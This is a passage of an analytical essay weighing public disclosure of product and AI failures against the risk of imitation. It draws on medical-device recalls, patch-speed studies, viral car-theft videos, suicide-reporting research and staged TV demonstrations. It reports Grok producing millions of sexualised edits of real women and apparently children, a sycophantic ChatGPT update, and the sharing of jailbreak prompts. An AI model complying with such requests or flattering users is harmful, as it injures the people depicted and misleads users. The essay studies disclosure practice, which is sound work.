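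About a week later, on 27 June, Medtronic announced a recall. The company estimated that some 4,000 people in the United States still used the affected pumps, which included models Radcliffe had named eight years earlier. It could not adequately fix the old pumps with new software, so it offered patients newer ones. The timing suggests that a working attack persuaded officials more than a written description had, although discussions had gone on for many months and a recall may already have been close. The demonstration also put pressure on the company without showing strangers how to carry out the attack.

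Some patients did not want the repair because they had sought out old Medtronic pumps for the same weakness, which let them connect the pump to homemade software that adjusted their insulin automatically. A newer pump was safer against an attacker, but switching could mean losing a treatment that worked well.

The dispute over St. Jude Medical's heart devices was much more hostile. On 25 August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm, published claims that attackers could drain the batteries of St. Jude's pacemakers and defibrillators or make the devices malfunction. The firm had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it stood to profit if the price fell. MedSec, a security company, had found the flaws and taken them to Muddy Waters instead of St. Jude, in return for a fee and a share of any profits. MedSec argued that St. Jude would otherwise have buried the problem. St. Jude's shares fell about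 5% that day. The company denied the claims and sued for defamation.

Part of the evidence was weak. Muddy Waters had presented error messages as a sign that an attack had crashed a device. University of Michigan researchers got the same messages from a device that was working properly but wasn't connected to a heart. The broader accusation was better supported. On 9 January 2017 the FDA confirmed that attackers could exploit the home transmitter that communicates with the implants, and a software patch became available the same day. Abbott had bought St. Jude the week before. In April the FDA rebuked Abbott because St. Jude had not properly acted on an outside security assessment from 2014.

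St. Jude, like Fiat Chrysler, had therefore been warned more than two years before it was publicly accused, and it produced a patch within months of the accusation. This partly supports MedSec's distrust. But MedSec never tested whether St. Jude would have responded to a private report with a deadline, and its share of the profits gave it a reason not to. Short selling also rewards people for frightening investors, and patients with St. Jude implants were reading the same news.

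### The cost of alarming patients

A worried patient can't stop using a pacemaker the way a worried driver can stop using a car. After Muddy Waters published its claims, a cardiologist on MedSec's board advised patients to unplug their home transmitters. The FDA told patients to keep using them, because the transmitters let doctors spot heart problems and failing equipment early. In October 2016, St. Jude recalled some defibrillators whose batteries could run down without much warning, a fault linked to two deaths. There were no known cases of hackers harming a patient. Patients who unplugged their transmitters to avoid that theoretical danger would have lost some protection against the battery fault and missed the automatic patch in January.

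Repairs carry risks too. In August 2017 the FDA announced a software update for the pacemakers themselves, which were implanted in about 465,000 people in the United States. The update took about three minutes and had to be done at a clinic. Based on earlier updates, the FDA put the chance of a complete loss of function at 0.003% and the chance of losing the pacemaker's settings at 0.023%. At those rates, if every patient had gone, about 14 pacemakers would have failed and about 107 would have lost their settings. Doctors could prepare, for example by having a temporary pacemaker ready, and the FDA advised patients to discuss the update with them. It did not recommend replacing the implants, because surgery is riskier.

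In 2016 Radcliffe took a gentler approach to telling patients about flaws he had found in another insulin pump, Johnson & Johnson's OneTouch Ping. He reported them to the company in April, and in October it wrote to about 114,000 patients in the United States and Canada, explaining the problem and how to reduce the risk. Radcliffe published his findings at the same time, and compared giving up the pump over this danger to never flying because a plane might crash. Patients received practical advice the same day they learned of the flaws, but neither the letter nor the publication repaired the pumps.

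In December 2016 the FDA set out a similar approach in final guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*. It asks manufacturers to accept reports from outsiders, assess whether a flaw could harm patients, and adopt a policy of coordinated disclosure. If the risk is unacceptable, the company should tell customers within 30 days of learning about the flaw and describe any temporary protection. It should fix the flaw, check the repair and distribute it within 60 days. A company that meets these deadlines and shares information with others in the industry can avoid some formal reporting to the FDA if the flaw is not known to have caused deaths or serious injuries.

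Under the guidance, patients can be warned up to a month before the repair, unlike in an ordinary embargo, though the warning needn't explain how to carry out an attack. This makes sense for a pump whose wearer can turn off a wireless feature, but less so for an implant whose owner would worry without being able to do anything. In 2021 the FDA published further advice on explaining such flaws to patients in plain language, including what they should do and what benefits they would lose if they stopped using the device.

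Guidance does not bind companies, but a law that Congress passed in December 2022 requires manufacturers applying to sell new internet-capable devices to submit a plan for monitoring and fixing flaws, including procedures for coordinated disclosure. The requirement does little for devices already in use, such as those in which Radcliffe, Rios and Butts found flaws.

### Disclosure and patch speed

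People remember the dramatic cases, so famous ones can't show whether disclosure usually speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested this statistically in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that tracked software flaws. They compared how quickly companies released patches before and after a flaw became public, controlling for differences such as the severity of the flaw and the type of company.

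The researchers estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any particular day without disclosure. Disclosure would raise this to about 5%. If the chances stayed constant, the average wait would fall from 50 days to 20. Actual waits varied, and the researchers did not find that every company would save 30 days.

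The study is better evidence than a handful of news stories, but nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. A flaw may become public because it is obvious or because attackers are already using it, and a company might hurry to fix such a flaw even without publication. Companies that dealt with CERT/CC also knew that it would publish after 45 days, so some of them may have fixed flaws faster before publication, which would make the measured effect of publication too small.

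The data also come from the early 2000s, before many companies had security teams, bounty programmes or automatic updates, and they concern ordinary software. A carmaker or pump manufacturer has to test a repair for physical dangers and get it to the product, and disclosure can't make either task much easier.

More recent figures come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and normally gives companies 90 days to fix them before it publishes. In 2022 it said that companies had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier, and had fixed more than 90% of those it had reported since 2019. There was no comparison group without a deadline, and companies may take Google more seriously than an unknown researcher. Still, the figures show that companies can meet a firm deadline for most flaws, usually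 without the finder having to publish first.

Arora and colleagues also found that companies responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed a flaw. CERT/CC may be more convincing because it is well known, or it may handle flaws that companies consider important. Either way, the effect of disclosure seems to depend partly on who discloses a flaw and who hears about it.

### Which audience mattered

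In the car and device cases, the public rarely forced a repair on its own. It more often alerted an official who could demand records or press for a recall.

| Case | Audience that mattered most | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| GM, 2010–2015 | The company | Tried several partial fixes, then updated the cars remotely |
| Jeep, 2015 | The regulator, after the researchers set a public deadline | Turned a voluntary update into a recall |
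| Tesla robotaxis, June 2025 | The regulator, alerted by public videos | Asked questions, with no repair that outsiders can confirm |
| Tesla red lights, from October 2025 | The regulator, through owners' complaints | Opened an investigation and demanded Tesla's data |
| Waymo, from October 2025 | The regulator, alerted by public footage and then by schools | Investigated, asked about a recall, and later questioned whether it had worked |
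| Radcliffe's pump, 2011 | The public, and through it Congress | Pushed the FDA towards rules for new devices |
| St. Jude, 2016 | Investors first, then the regulator | Put pressure on the company, then confirmed the flaw |
| Medtronic, 2019 | The regulator, in private | Saw a working attack shortly before the recall |

Some of these judgments are uncertain because companies seldom admit which pressure made them act. In the Jeep case, the public and the regulator learned the details within a day of each other. At St. Jude, the change of owner may also have affected the timing.

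The Medtronic case comes closest to combining the persuasiveness of a demonstration with the caution of a private report, but few users could build such an app or get a meeting with FDA officials. Drivers can report failures more easily. If a car runs a red light, its owner can file a complaint with NHTSA that gives the exact place and software version, and keep the footage. The owner can also post the video, but the agency counts the complaint, and several complaints about the same intersection can reveal a repeatable failure.

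## Whether public demonstrations lead others to imitate them

A video that brings a failure to a regulator's attention also reaches people who might want to cause the same failure. Some videos show only that the failure is possible, leaving viewers to work out the method themselves, while others give exact instructions. Some people also copy a demonstration mainly for attention, after seeing how many views the last one got.

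A public demonstration may lead others to imitate it by teaching them the method or by showing them that it attracts attention. The difference matters because withholding the instructions stops only the people who need them. A post with a million views may encourage someone who wants an audience, even if it doesn't explain the method.

The imitation effect is also hard to measure, because some of the people who misuse a product after a video appears would have done so anyway. A convincing study needs a comparison with places or products that the video affected less or not at all. Researchers have made such comparisons for car theft, and weaker before-and-after ones for suicide, but almost none for AI.

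### The Kia and Hyundai videos

Many Kia and Hyundai cars built for the US market between 2011 and 2021 lacked an immobiliser, which keeps the engine from starting without the right key. In 2021 teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves stealing these cars by a simple method. The videos suddenly became popular nationwide in June 2022, and *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) uses that timing to estimate how many thefts the videos caused.

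The study uses police records from 60 large cities to compare thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other makes in the same city. The two moved roughly in parallel until June 2022. The gap that opened afterwards measures the videos' effect, assuming the two would have stayed parallel without them. Over the next 15 months, thefts of Kias and Hyundais were about 7.5 times the expected level (a 656% increase). In an average city, they rose from about 10 a month to about 75. Rollins estimates that there were 64,000 additional thefts in total.

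Google searches for the videos' main hashtag jumped around 1 June, about a month before searches about Kia and Hyundai thefts rose sharply. This timing makes it less likely that the thefts made the videos popular, rather than the other way round.

A second test uses the fact that the videos came from Milwaukee, so people with friends there were more likely to see them early. Rollins measured each city's ties to Milwaukee with an index of Facebook friendships and split the cities into two groups by the strength of those ties. Thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose to about 5.2 times the expected level in the less connected cities and about 8 times in the more connected ones, or roughly 55% higher. It is hard to see why an ordinary crime wave would follow Facebook friendships in this way. The difference stayed large when Rollins allowed for poverty, unemployment, crime rates and other differences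 between the cities, although the statistical evidence was weaker in two of these checks.

Arrests give some idea of the motive. In a larger sample of 825 police departments, arrests for car theft rose about 16% more in the connected places than in the others. The extra rise was about 27% for minors and 33% for people aged 18 to 25, and there was no clear rise for people aged 31 to 35. Most other crimes did not increase, so the new thieves don't seem to have wanted the cars for robberies. Rollins concludes that they mostly wanted attention from their peers. This is plausible but not proven, because young people also use social media more and may have seen more of the videos, and the monthly arrest figures are noisy.

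Rollins's study is a working paper, and it can't show who watched a video before stealing a car. News reports also spread the story, and some thieves may have learned from them. Because the videos both taught the method and advertised the thrill, the study can't be used to estimate how many thefts a video without the method would have caused. The method could also spread without viral videos. Rollins left out Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles because thefts there had already risen before June 2022 (by more than 2,500% in Milwaukee), apparently as local thieves taught one another.

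The teenagers in the videos were also not trying to get the flaw fixed. A researcher who published it as a warning might have attracted a different audience. But instructions work equally well for any reader, and these thefts show what can happen when they are easy to follow and the product is common.

### Whether removing the videos helped

Platforms took down many of the theft videos, but nobody has shown that this reduced thefts. Rollins did not test it. *‘Performance crime’ on TikTok and YouTube is driving up car thefts* (Lauer and Hadero, 2023) reports that Hyundai worked with TikTok and other platforms to remove the videos, but that new waves of thefts followed as new videos appeared. TikTok denied that such challenges had ever trended on its site. It said that, of the videos it removed in late 2022 for dangerous acts and challenges, it took down 82% within 24 hours. That figure leaves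 out videos it never removed, and a popular video can reach many people in a day.

Uneven enforcement may have moved the videos from TikTok to Instagram. VICE's *‘Kia Boys’ Trend Fueling Nationwide Crime Wave Is Running Rampant on Instagram* found dozens of theft accounts on Instagram with thousands of followers each, while a search on TikTok found only one with more than 1,000. A Connecticut woman whose car had been stolen estimated that she had sent Instagram around 500 reports, none of which succeeded. One account she reported grew to 38,000 followers before it disappeared, and its successor disappeared the weekend after VICE asked Instagram's owner about it. VICE said it could not establish whether Instagram's moderation directly affected thefts. Thefts might have risen even faster if TikTok had removed nothing.

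A former police officer told Lauer and Hadero about a similar wave of thefts of General Motors cars in the 1990s. He said that method also spread around the country, but a thief first had to meet someone who knew it. If he is right, removing videos can slow the spread of a method, which helps if the maker uses the time to repair the product.

Kia and Hyundai started offering a software upgrade in February 2023, eight months after the videos became popular. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a study of insurance claims, cars with the upgrade had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without it. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves damaged them before discovering that the method no longer worked. Owners chose whether to install the upgrade, so careful owners may have been more likely to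 install it, although the institute adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the car's location.

The upgrade reached owners slowly. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) reports that fewer than a third of the eligible cars had it by December 2023, and that theft claims were still rising slowly in the second half of that year. By December 2024, claims for the eligible cars had fallen about 70% from their peak. Claims also fell for cars without the upgrade, which suggests that thieves had lost interest or no longer expected to succeed. Even so, the eligible cars had 10 or 11 theft claims a year for every 1,000 insured, compared with an average of below three for all makes.

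### Suicide reporting

Research on suicide reporting better separates the effect of publishing a method from the effect of publishing the story. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, combined studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news coverage. They reviewed 31 studies and based their main results on the 20 with a lower risk of bias.

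After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13%, with a margin of error from 8% to 18%. The increase was typically measured over about four weeks. When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. The University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020) calculates that a 13% increase for one month would mean around 70 additional deaths in the UK, where about 540 people a month died by suicide in 2018.

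Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that readers may identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as a normal response to trouble, or learn about a method. The results fit all three explanations. Total suicides also rose, so people apparently did not just switch methods. The larger increase for the reported method suggests that details had their own influence. However, the two percentages have different bases. A 30% rise in a method used in a tenth of suicides adds only 3% to the total, so the method can't account for most of the overall increase unless it is common.

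For suicide reporting in general, the analysis found no clear link. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% change, and the margin of error included zero. This result rests on only five studies, most of which looked only a day or so ahead. The studies also combined very different kinds of articles. Stories about people who got through a crisis may prevent suicides, which could have masked harm from other stories.

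Reports of ordinary people's suicides may also lead to imitation. Cheng, Chen and Yip (2017), in *Media effects on suicide methods*, compared 6,308 newspaper reports with 6,958 suicides in Hong Kong between 1998 and 2005. Only one celebrity died by suicide there in those years, yet reports were followed by more suicides of the same broad type, mostly within a day or two. The study estimates about one additional death for every two articles. Taken literally, that would mean the reports caused nearly half of all suicides in the city, which is hard to believe. The estimate of the link's size is therefore less reliable than the timing evidence that a link existed.

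None of these studies could assign news coverage at random, so they can't prove that it caused the deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak or null results on celebrities may have gone unpublished, in which case the 13% is too high. But some of the celebrities were regional politicians whom few people knew, so the 13% would be too low for a film star.

Many countries have guidelines that ask journalists reporting on suicide to leave out the method and say where readers can get help. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 before-and-after studies of such guidelines from 11 countries. After the guidelines came out, articles were about 33% more likely to leave out the method. They were also more likely to give accurate facts about suicide and less likely to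 blame a death on a single cause. The evidence of improvement was unclear for the other ten recommendations the researchers examined.

Only three of the studies counted suicides. Together they found 3% fewer suicides after the guidelines, but the result is compatible with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Scotti Requena and colleagues, some of whom had written studies they were reviewing, think the guidelines probably help and are unlikely to do harm. In Austria, the fall in suicides was clearest in regions where journalists had worked closely with the guidelines' writers.

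The guidelines show that journalists can learn to report an event without describing the method. Someone reporting an AI failure could likewise say that a chatbot gave a suicidal teenager dangerous instructions, but leave out the instructions and the prompt. The 13% figure should not be applied to other kinds of misuse, because most people who read about a jailbreak are not in a crisis, and those who copy it usually hurt somebody else.

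### Attacks after exploit code appears

A flaw may already be hurting people before anyone publishes it. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, then at the security company Symantec, studied 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before they became public. On average, the attacks had gone on for about ten months before disclosure. Afterward, the number of attacks at least doubled, and in the most extreme case it rose by a factor of 100,000. These flaws were not typical, since skilled attackers had already thought them worth exploiting, but the study supports both the argument that secrecy leaves victims exposed and the argument that publicity attracts more attackers.

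Publishing working code can help attackers further. In July 2026 criminals were exploiting two flaws in WordPress, a program that runs many websites. Field Effect's *WordPress wp2shell attacks escalate following public PoC release* (2026) reports that searches for vulnerable sites expanded rapidly after a proof of concept appeared, and that intruders had stolen passwords and planted malicious files. Field Effect is a security firm and benefits when customers are worried, and attacks might have grown anyway as more people learned of the flaws.

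Three months later, a much more alarming pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites, did less damage than experts had feared. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs stayed unfixed. In 2026 a team called Calif, with some help from AI, developed working exploits and reported them privately, but the details leaked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how the leak turned a routine repair into an emergency, with some websites shutting down as a precaution.

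PHP's maintainers released the fix on 21 October. According to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the fix came out. Exploit code was appearing at about the same time (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026). Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) notes that code described as working in public collections varied in effectiveness.

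By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked yet, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses by the morning of 26 October, and 171 of those addresses had moved beyond probing. The article also describes 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which the researcher running them had deliberately set up to favour attackers. As of that afternoon, nobody had reported mass exploitation. One security firm had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but it withdrew the statement two days later.

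Accounts from the following weeks differ. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of website hacks. Five days later, Ferreira (2026) described the exploit as ravaging servers in the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

At least in the first days, many attackers knew that the flaws existed, but few seem to have had a reliable way to exploit them. Another security firm, Trail of Bits, said it had built an exploit that worked on ordinary servers, but it did not release the code. Withholding the code may have protected many websites, although the fix and the difficulty of the attack also helped. Withholding a jailbreak is less protective if readers can write a similar prompt from the general idea alone.

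When a fix is released, attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. This is dangerous when millions of servers are still running the old version, but much less of a problem for a hosted chatbot.

### Grok's image edits

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted. Many users asked it, in public replies, to strip women down to bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results underneath. Anyone scrolling past could see what Grok would do and the request that had made it do so.

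*The New York Times* counted about 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center's estimate is higher partly because it covers a longer period and includes men and children. On either estimate, there were far too many sexualised images for a few determined abusers to have produced.

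There are signs that people were copying one another. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's output then rose roughly fourteenfold, from about 312,000 images of all kinds in the nine days before his post. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the feature was new. Reuters described a more direct case in which users had Grok undress a musician in Rio de Janeiro in images. When she protested on X, others asked it for more explicit pictures of her. People who publicise such abuse to stop it can therefore attract more of it, especially when the post names the victim and the tool is easy to reach.

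The requests needed no technical skill, so users mainly learned that Grok would comply and that other people were making such requests openly. Cropping the prompts out of screenshots would have made little difference, because anyone could guess them.

Public posts also made the abuse easy to count, and officials reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok around 10 January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. Around 9 January, X had begun allowing only paying users to use Grok's image tools in public replies, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters journalists later tested Grok on photos of themselves and one another and found that it still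 often produced sexualised images, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimated rate works out to about 270,000 sexualised images a day from Grok. The restrictions came within about two weeks, which is fast compared with car recalls, but by then the number of victims was already very large. A private report might not have worked better, since the company could see what its chatbot was posting.

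### Jailbreaks and filmed driving

Jailbreaks usually take more ingenuity than the requests to Grok did, but they also spread. In 2023 researchers who collected jailbreak prompts from forums, chat groups and websites found that people shared and refined them, and that some effective ones stayed online for months. The findings don't show how many readers used the prompts to cause harm.

Attention seems to matter more in a recent trend among Tesla owners. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, describes clips on Instagram, TikTok and X of drivers who sleep, play video games or type on a laptop while the car drives itself. He writes that owners used to hide such behaviour but now post it with captions. Some boast of beating the system that checks whether the driver is watching the road.

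A clip like this is useful evidence that the monitoring can fail, but it may also show viewers how to defeat it, and the driver has endangered other people on the road to make it. Whether the clips cause more drivers to do the same is unknown. Lambert found them in large numbers, but the habit could be spreading for other reasons, such as drivers' growing trust in the software, and more of those drivers may now be filming it. Measuring imitation would require records of how often the cars caught inattentive drivers before and after particular clips became popular, which Tesla may have.

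Even a careful demonstration can prompt risky imitations. After the Dawn Project released its mannequin video, some Tesla owners tried to refute it by driving at their own children. Leaving out technical details would not have stopped them, because they weren't trying to cause the failure.

### Speed against imitation

Publicity can speed up repairs, as some of the car, device and software cases suggest, but it can also increase misuse until the repair arrives. A simple model with invented numbers can compare these effects. Suppose people misuse a flaw at a constant rate until the company's fix ends the misuse completely. If the finder keeps the flaw private, people misuse it 2 times a day and the company takes 90 days to fix it. If the finder publishes the flaw with instructions for reproducing it, people misuse it 20 times a day, but the company may fix it sooner.

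| Choice | Misuses a day | Days until the fix | Total misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it private | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Publish, fixed in a week | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Publish, fixed in nine days | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Publish, fixed in a month | 20 | 30 | 600 |

Suppose a failure is misused twice a day while it is secret and takes 90 days to fix, and publishing it raises misuse to 20 times a day. Publishing then reduces total misuse only if the fix comes in less than 9 days. In general, if publishing multiplies daily misuse by ten, it has to make the repair more than ten times faster. If disclosure sped up the repair by the factor of about two and a half that Arora and colleagues estimated, the fix would take 36 days and the total would be 720 misuses, four times as many as under secrecy. With that speedup, publishing would reduce total misuse only if it multiplied daily misuse by less than about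 two and a half.

Companies can sometimes fix hosted AI products within a nine-day limit. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update after three days, but Anthropic took 18 days to block the Fable 5 technique. At 20 misuses a day, 18 days would mean 360 misuses, twice as many as in the private case.

The result changes a great deal if the finder publishes a demonstration without the prompt. If that raised misuse only to 4 a day, the company would have up to 45 days before publication did more harm than silence. This is the strongest practical reason to leave out the prompt, as long as readers can't easily guess it and the evidence is still convincing enough to make the company act.

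The model also assumes that the company eventually acts on a private report. Suppose that half of all companies ignore such reports, and that their products are each misused twice a day for a year, or 730 times. Private reporting then leads to an average of 455 misuses, and publication leads to fewer if the fix comes within 22 days. An embargo may also fail, as PHP's did. If this one leaked after 30 days and the fix took another 10, there would be 60 misuses before the leak and 200 after.

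Real misuse varies over time and can continue after a fix appears. Thefts of Kias and Hyundais kept growing for about eight months after the videos became popular, and many of the cars still lacked the upgrade two years later. Some copies of an open-weight model may never get the fix. Interest may also fade without a fix, once people tire of the joke or stunt.

Counting misuses treats them all as equally bad. One person who follows a recipe for a chemical weapon could do more harm than thousands who trick a chatbot into swearing, so someone who finds a dangerous enough recipe should withhold it even if publishing it would bring a fix within a day. The model also leaves out any effect on later products. A company embarrassed once in public may test its next product more carefully, which could save more people than the original fix. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to quantify it.

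The largest omission is harm that involves no misuse, as with the ibuprofen answer. In such cases, the number of people hurt each day could start falling as soon as someone posts the screenshot.

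## Whether a user's demonstration can be trusted

Leaving the prompt out of a post limits misuse but gives readers less to check, and people sometimes stage or invent failures. For example, two American television programmes once filmed vehicles that someone had secretly rigged. Later inquiries mostly cleared one vehicle but left serious doubts about the other.

### The Audi that moved by itself

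On 23 November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported on the Audi 5000, a saloon that drivers said would surge forward while they pressed the brake. Viewers saw an Audi's accelerator pedal go down by itself, but did not learn that William Rosenbluth, a consultant to people suing Audi, had drilled a hole in the transmission and piped in fluid. *Lurching Into Reverse* (Farrell, 1998) reports that Rosenbluth said the programme knew what he was doing. The producer, Allan Maraynes, thought it was obvious that Rosenbluth was conducting a test.

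The programme also interviewed Kristi Bradosky, whose Audi had crushed her six-year-old son. She insisted that her foot had been on the brake. The programme left out a police officer's written statement that her foot had slipped onto the accelerator. Maraynes told Farrell that Bradosky denied having said this to the officer. The family lost its case against Audi.

Pollard and Sussman (1989), in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, a study for NHTSA, worked out what a trick like Rosenbluth's would require. In Audis built before the 1984 model year, a rigid linkage connected the throttle to a valve in the transmission. Fluid could pull the throttle open only at a pressure of at least 117 pounds per square inch, but the pressure there normally never exceeded 85. Several parts would have to fail together, leaving obvious damage that investigators did not find. From 1984 Audi used a linkage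 that could not open the throttle, yet the rate of complaints did not fall, as it should have if the transmission had been causing the accidents.

The study concluded that most of the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, though anyone who believed the film would have looked for a fault in the transmission. The car was partly to blame, because its pedals were easy to confuse and a faulty idle control part could make it surge for up to two seconds. The surge was too weak to explain the accidents, but it could startle a driver into stamping on the accelerator. Volkswagen, which imported Audis, recalled the part. Audi also added a lock that kept drivers from shifting out of park without a foot on the brake, and reports of sudden acceleration dwindled.

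The broadcast may also have distorted the investigators' evidence. NHTSA calculated in October 1988 that it had received 556 complaints of unintended acceleration for every 100,000 Audi 5000s, compared with 28 for cars in general. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* notes that media attention had raised the Audi figure. Publicity can't account for all the complaints, since Volkswagen had already recalled the car over its pedals in 1982 and 1983.

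Audi's American sales fell from 74,061 in 1985 to an average of about 14,000 a year in the early 1990s, though the recalls and accident reports would have put off some buyers anyway. *Manufacturing the Audi Scare*, a Manhattan Institute opinion article, described the drilled transmission in December 1989, but CBS never retracted the story. The programme's executive producer argued that Audi's design changes proved the story right. In 2014 an Illinois court ruled for Audi in a 1987 lawsuit because the owners had not shown an actual defect, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2015). Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, still disputes the official explanation.

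### The truck that caught fire

On 17 November 1992 NBC's *Dateline* reported that General Motors pickups were prone to catch fire in side collisions because their fuel tanks sat outside the frame. Most of the 15-minute segment dealt with lawsuits and expert testimony, but 55 seconds showed a crash demonstration arranged by NBC. The crew fitted two trucks with toy rocket engines to make sparks and pushed old cars downhill into them. According to the New York Law Journal's *The Inside Edition of ‘GM v. NBC’* (1993), one crash caused a small fire and the other caused none. NBC exaggerated the fire and did not tell viewers about the rockets. Olson's *It Didn't Start With Dateline NBC* (1993) adds that the fuel tank was overfilled and its cap was loose.

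GM found this out by getting more footage from a local fire department and finding the wrecked trucks in a salvage yard. GM sued NBC on 8 February 1993 and presented its evidence at a press conference. NBC apologised on air the next day and paid GM $2 million. It also banned "unscientific demonstrations" from its hard news stories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*.

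NBC said it had not mentioned the rockets because its consultants did not think the rockets had started the fire. The consultants blamed a broken headlamp, and lawyers who investigated for NBC thought the footage seemed to support that explanation. GM blamed the rockets. Even if NBC's consultants were right, viewers could not consider whether the rockets had caused the fire.

The trucks may really have been dangerous. NHTSA's staff wanted to close their investigation in 1993 because they found the risk of fatal fires only slightly higher than in rival pickups. The transport secretary, Federico Peña, overruled them in October 1994. He made an initial finding that the trucks were defective and said about 150 people had died in the fires, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The government never made a final decision, according to its settlement with GM (Federal Register, 1995). GM paid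 $51 million towards safety programmes and did not have to recall the trucks.

NBC's staged crash helped GM, the company it accused. Days before GM sued NBC, a jury had awarded $105.2 million to the parents of a teenager who died in one of the trucks, but GM's evidence of rigging shifted press coverage in GM's favor. Pew Research Center's March 1993 survey report, *NBC's Believability Burned*, found that NBC also lost some of the public's trust.

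### Rober's painted wall

Viewers disagreed about what Mark Rober had tested in his video of a Tesla, though nobody has shown that he rigged the test. Rober, a former NASA engineer with a popular YouTube channel, published the video on 15 March 2025. A Tesla on Autopilot drove through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. It also hit a child mannequin and failed in simulated rain and fog. Tangermann, a writer at Futurism, reported that a Lexus with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, passed every test.

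Critics complained that Rober had not used FSD, Tesla's more advanced system. The Express Tribune quotes one who said nothing was switched on when the car hit the wall and the video was meant to promote Luminar, the lidar company. According to NDTV, Rober then posted what he called the raw footage, which showed Autopilot switching off 17 frames before the impact, and said his feet had not touched the pedals. At 30 frames a second, a common video speed, that is just over half a second, too late for a driver to stop. If the footage is genuine, Autopilot was on for nearly all of the approach.

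A Tesla owner, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test. A Cybertruck running version 13 of FSD stopped at the wall, but version 12 failed, as Rober's car had. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) presents the result as debunking Rober, but it is not evidence about Autopilot, the system Rober used. Rober's title, *Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?*, encouraged confusion between the two systems because it didn't name the one he had tested. The Dawn Project's film led to a similar argument over whether FSD was on.

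A demonstration can enter official records despite such arguments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that had an entry for the test two days after the video appeared. The entry, *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), classes the test as a hazard because nobody was hurt but the weakness could plausibly lead to harm.

### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

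Anyone can fake a chatbot's answer by editing the text in a screenshot. In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, summaries that a model writes above the search results. Some real ones gave absurd advice, such as putting glue in pizza sauce, but fake ones circulated too. Later that month Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that there had been a very large number of faked screenshots. Some showed dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy, leaving dogs in cars, and depression, and Reid said those answers had never appeared.

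Reid suggested that people who saw a suspicious screenshot run the search themselves. But Google was also removing bad answers, so a reader who got a different result could not tell whether the screenshot was fake or Google had just fixed a real failure. Unannounced updates to other hosted models create the same doubt. The company running the model may have kept a record of its answers, but it also has an interest in the outcome.

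A genuine screenshot can also mislead. Suppose the man who takes warfarin had told the chatbot ten messages earlier that he had stopped taking it, or had asked it to play a game in which it answered every question with "yes". The ibuprofen answer would look just as bad in a cropped image. A chatbot's answer may also depend on information that doesn't appear in the conversation, such as preferences the user saved months ago, facts stored from other chats, or instructions from the company that built the app.

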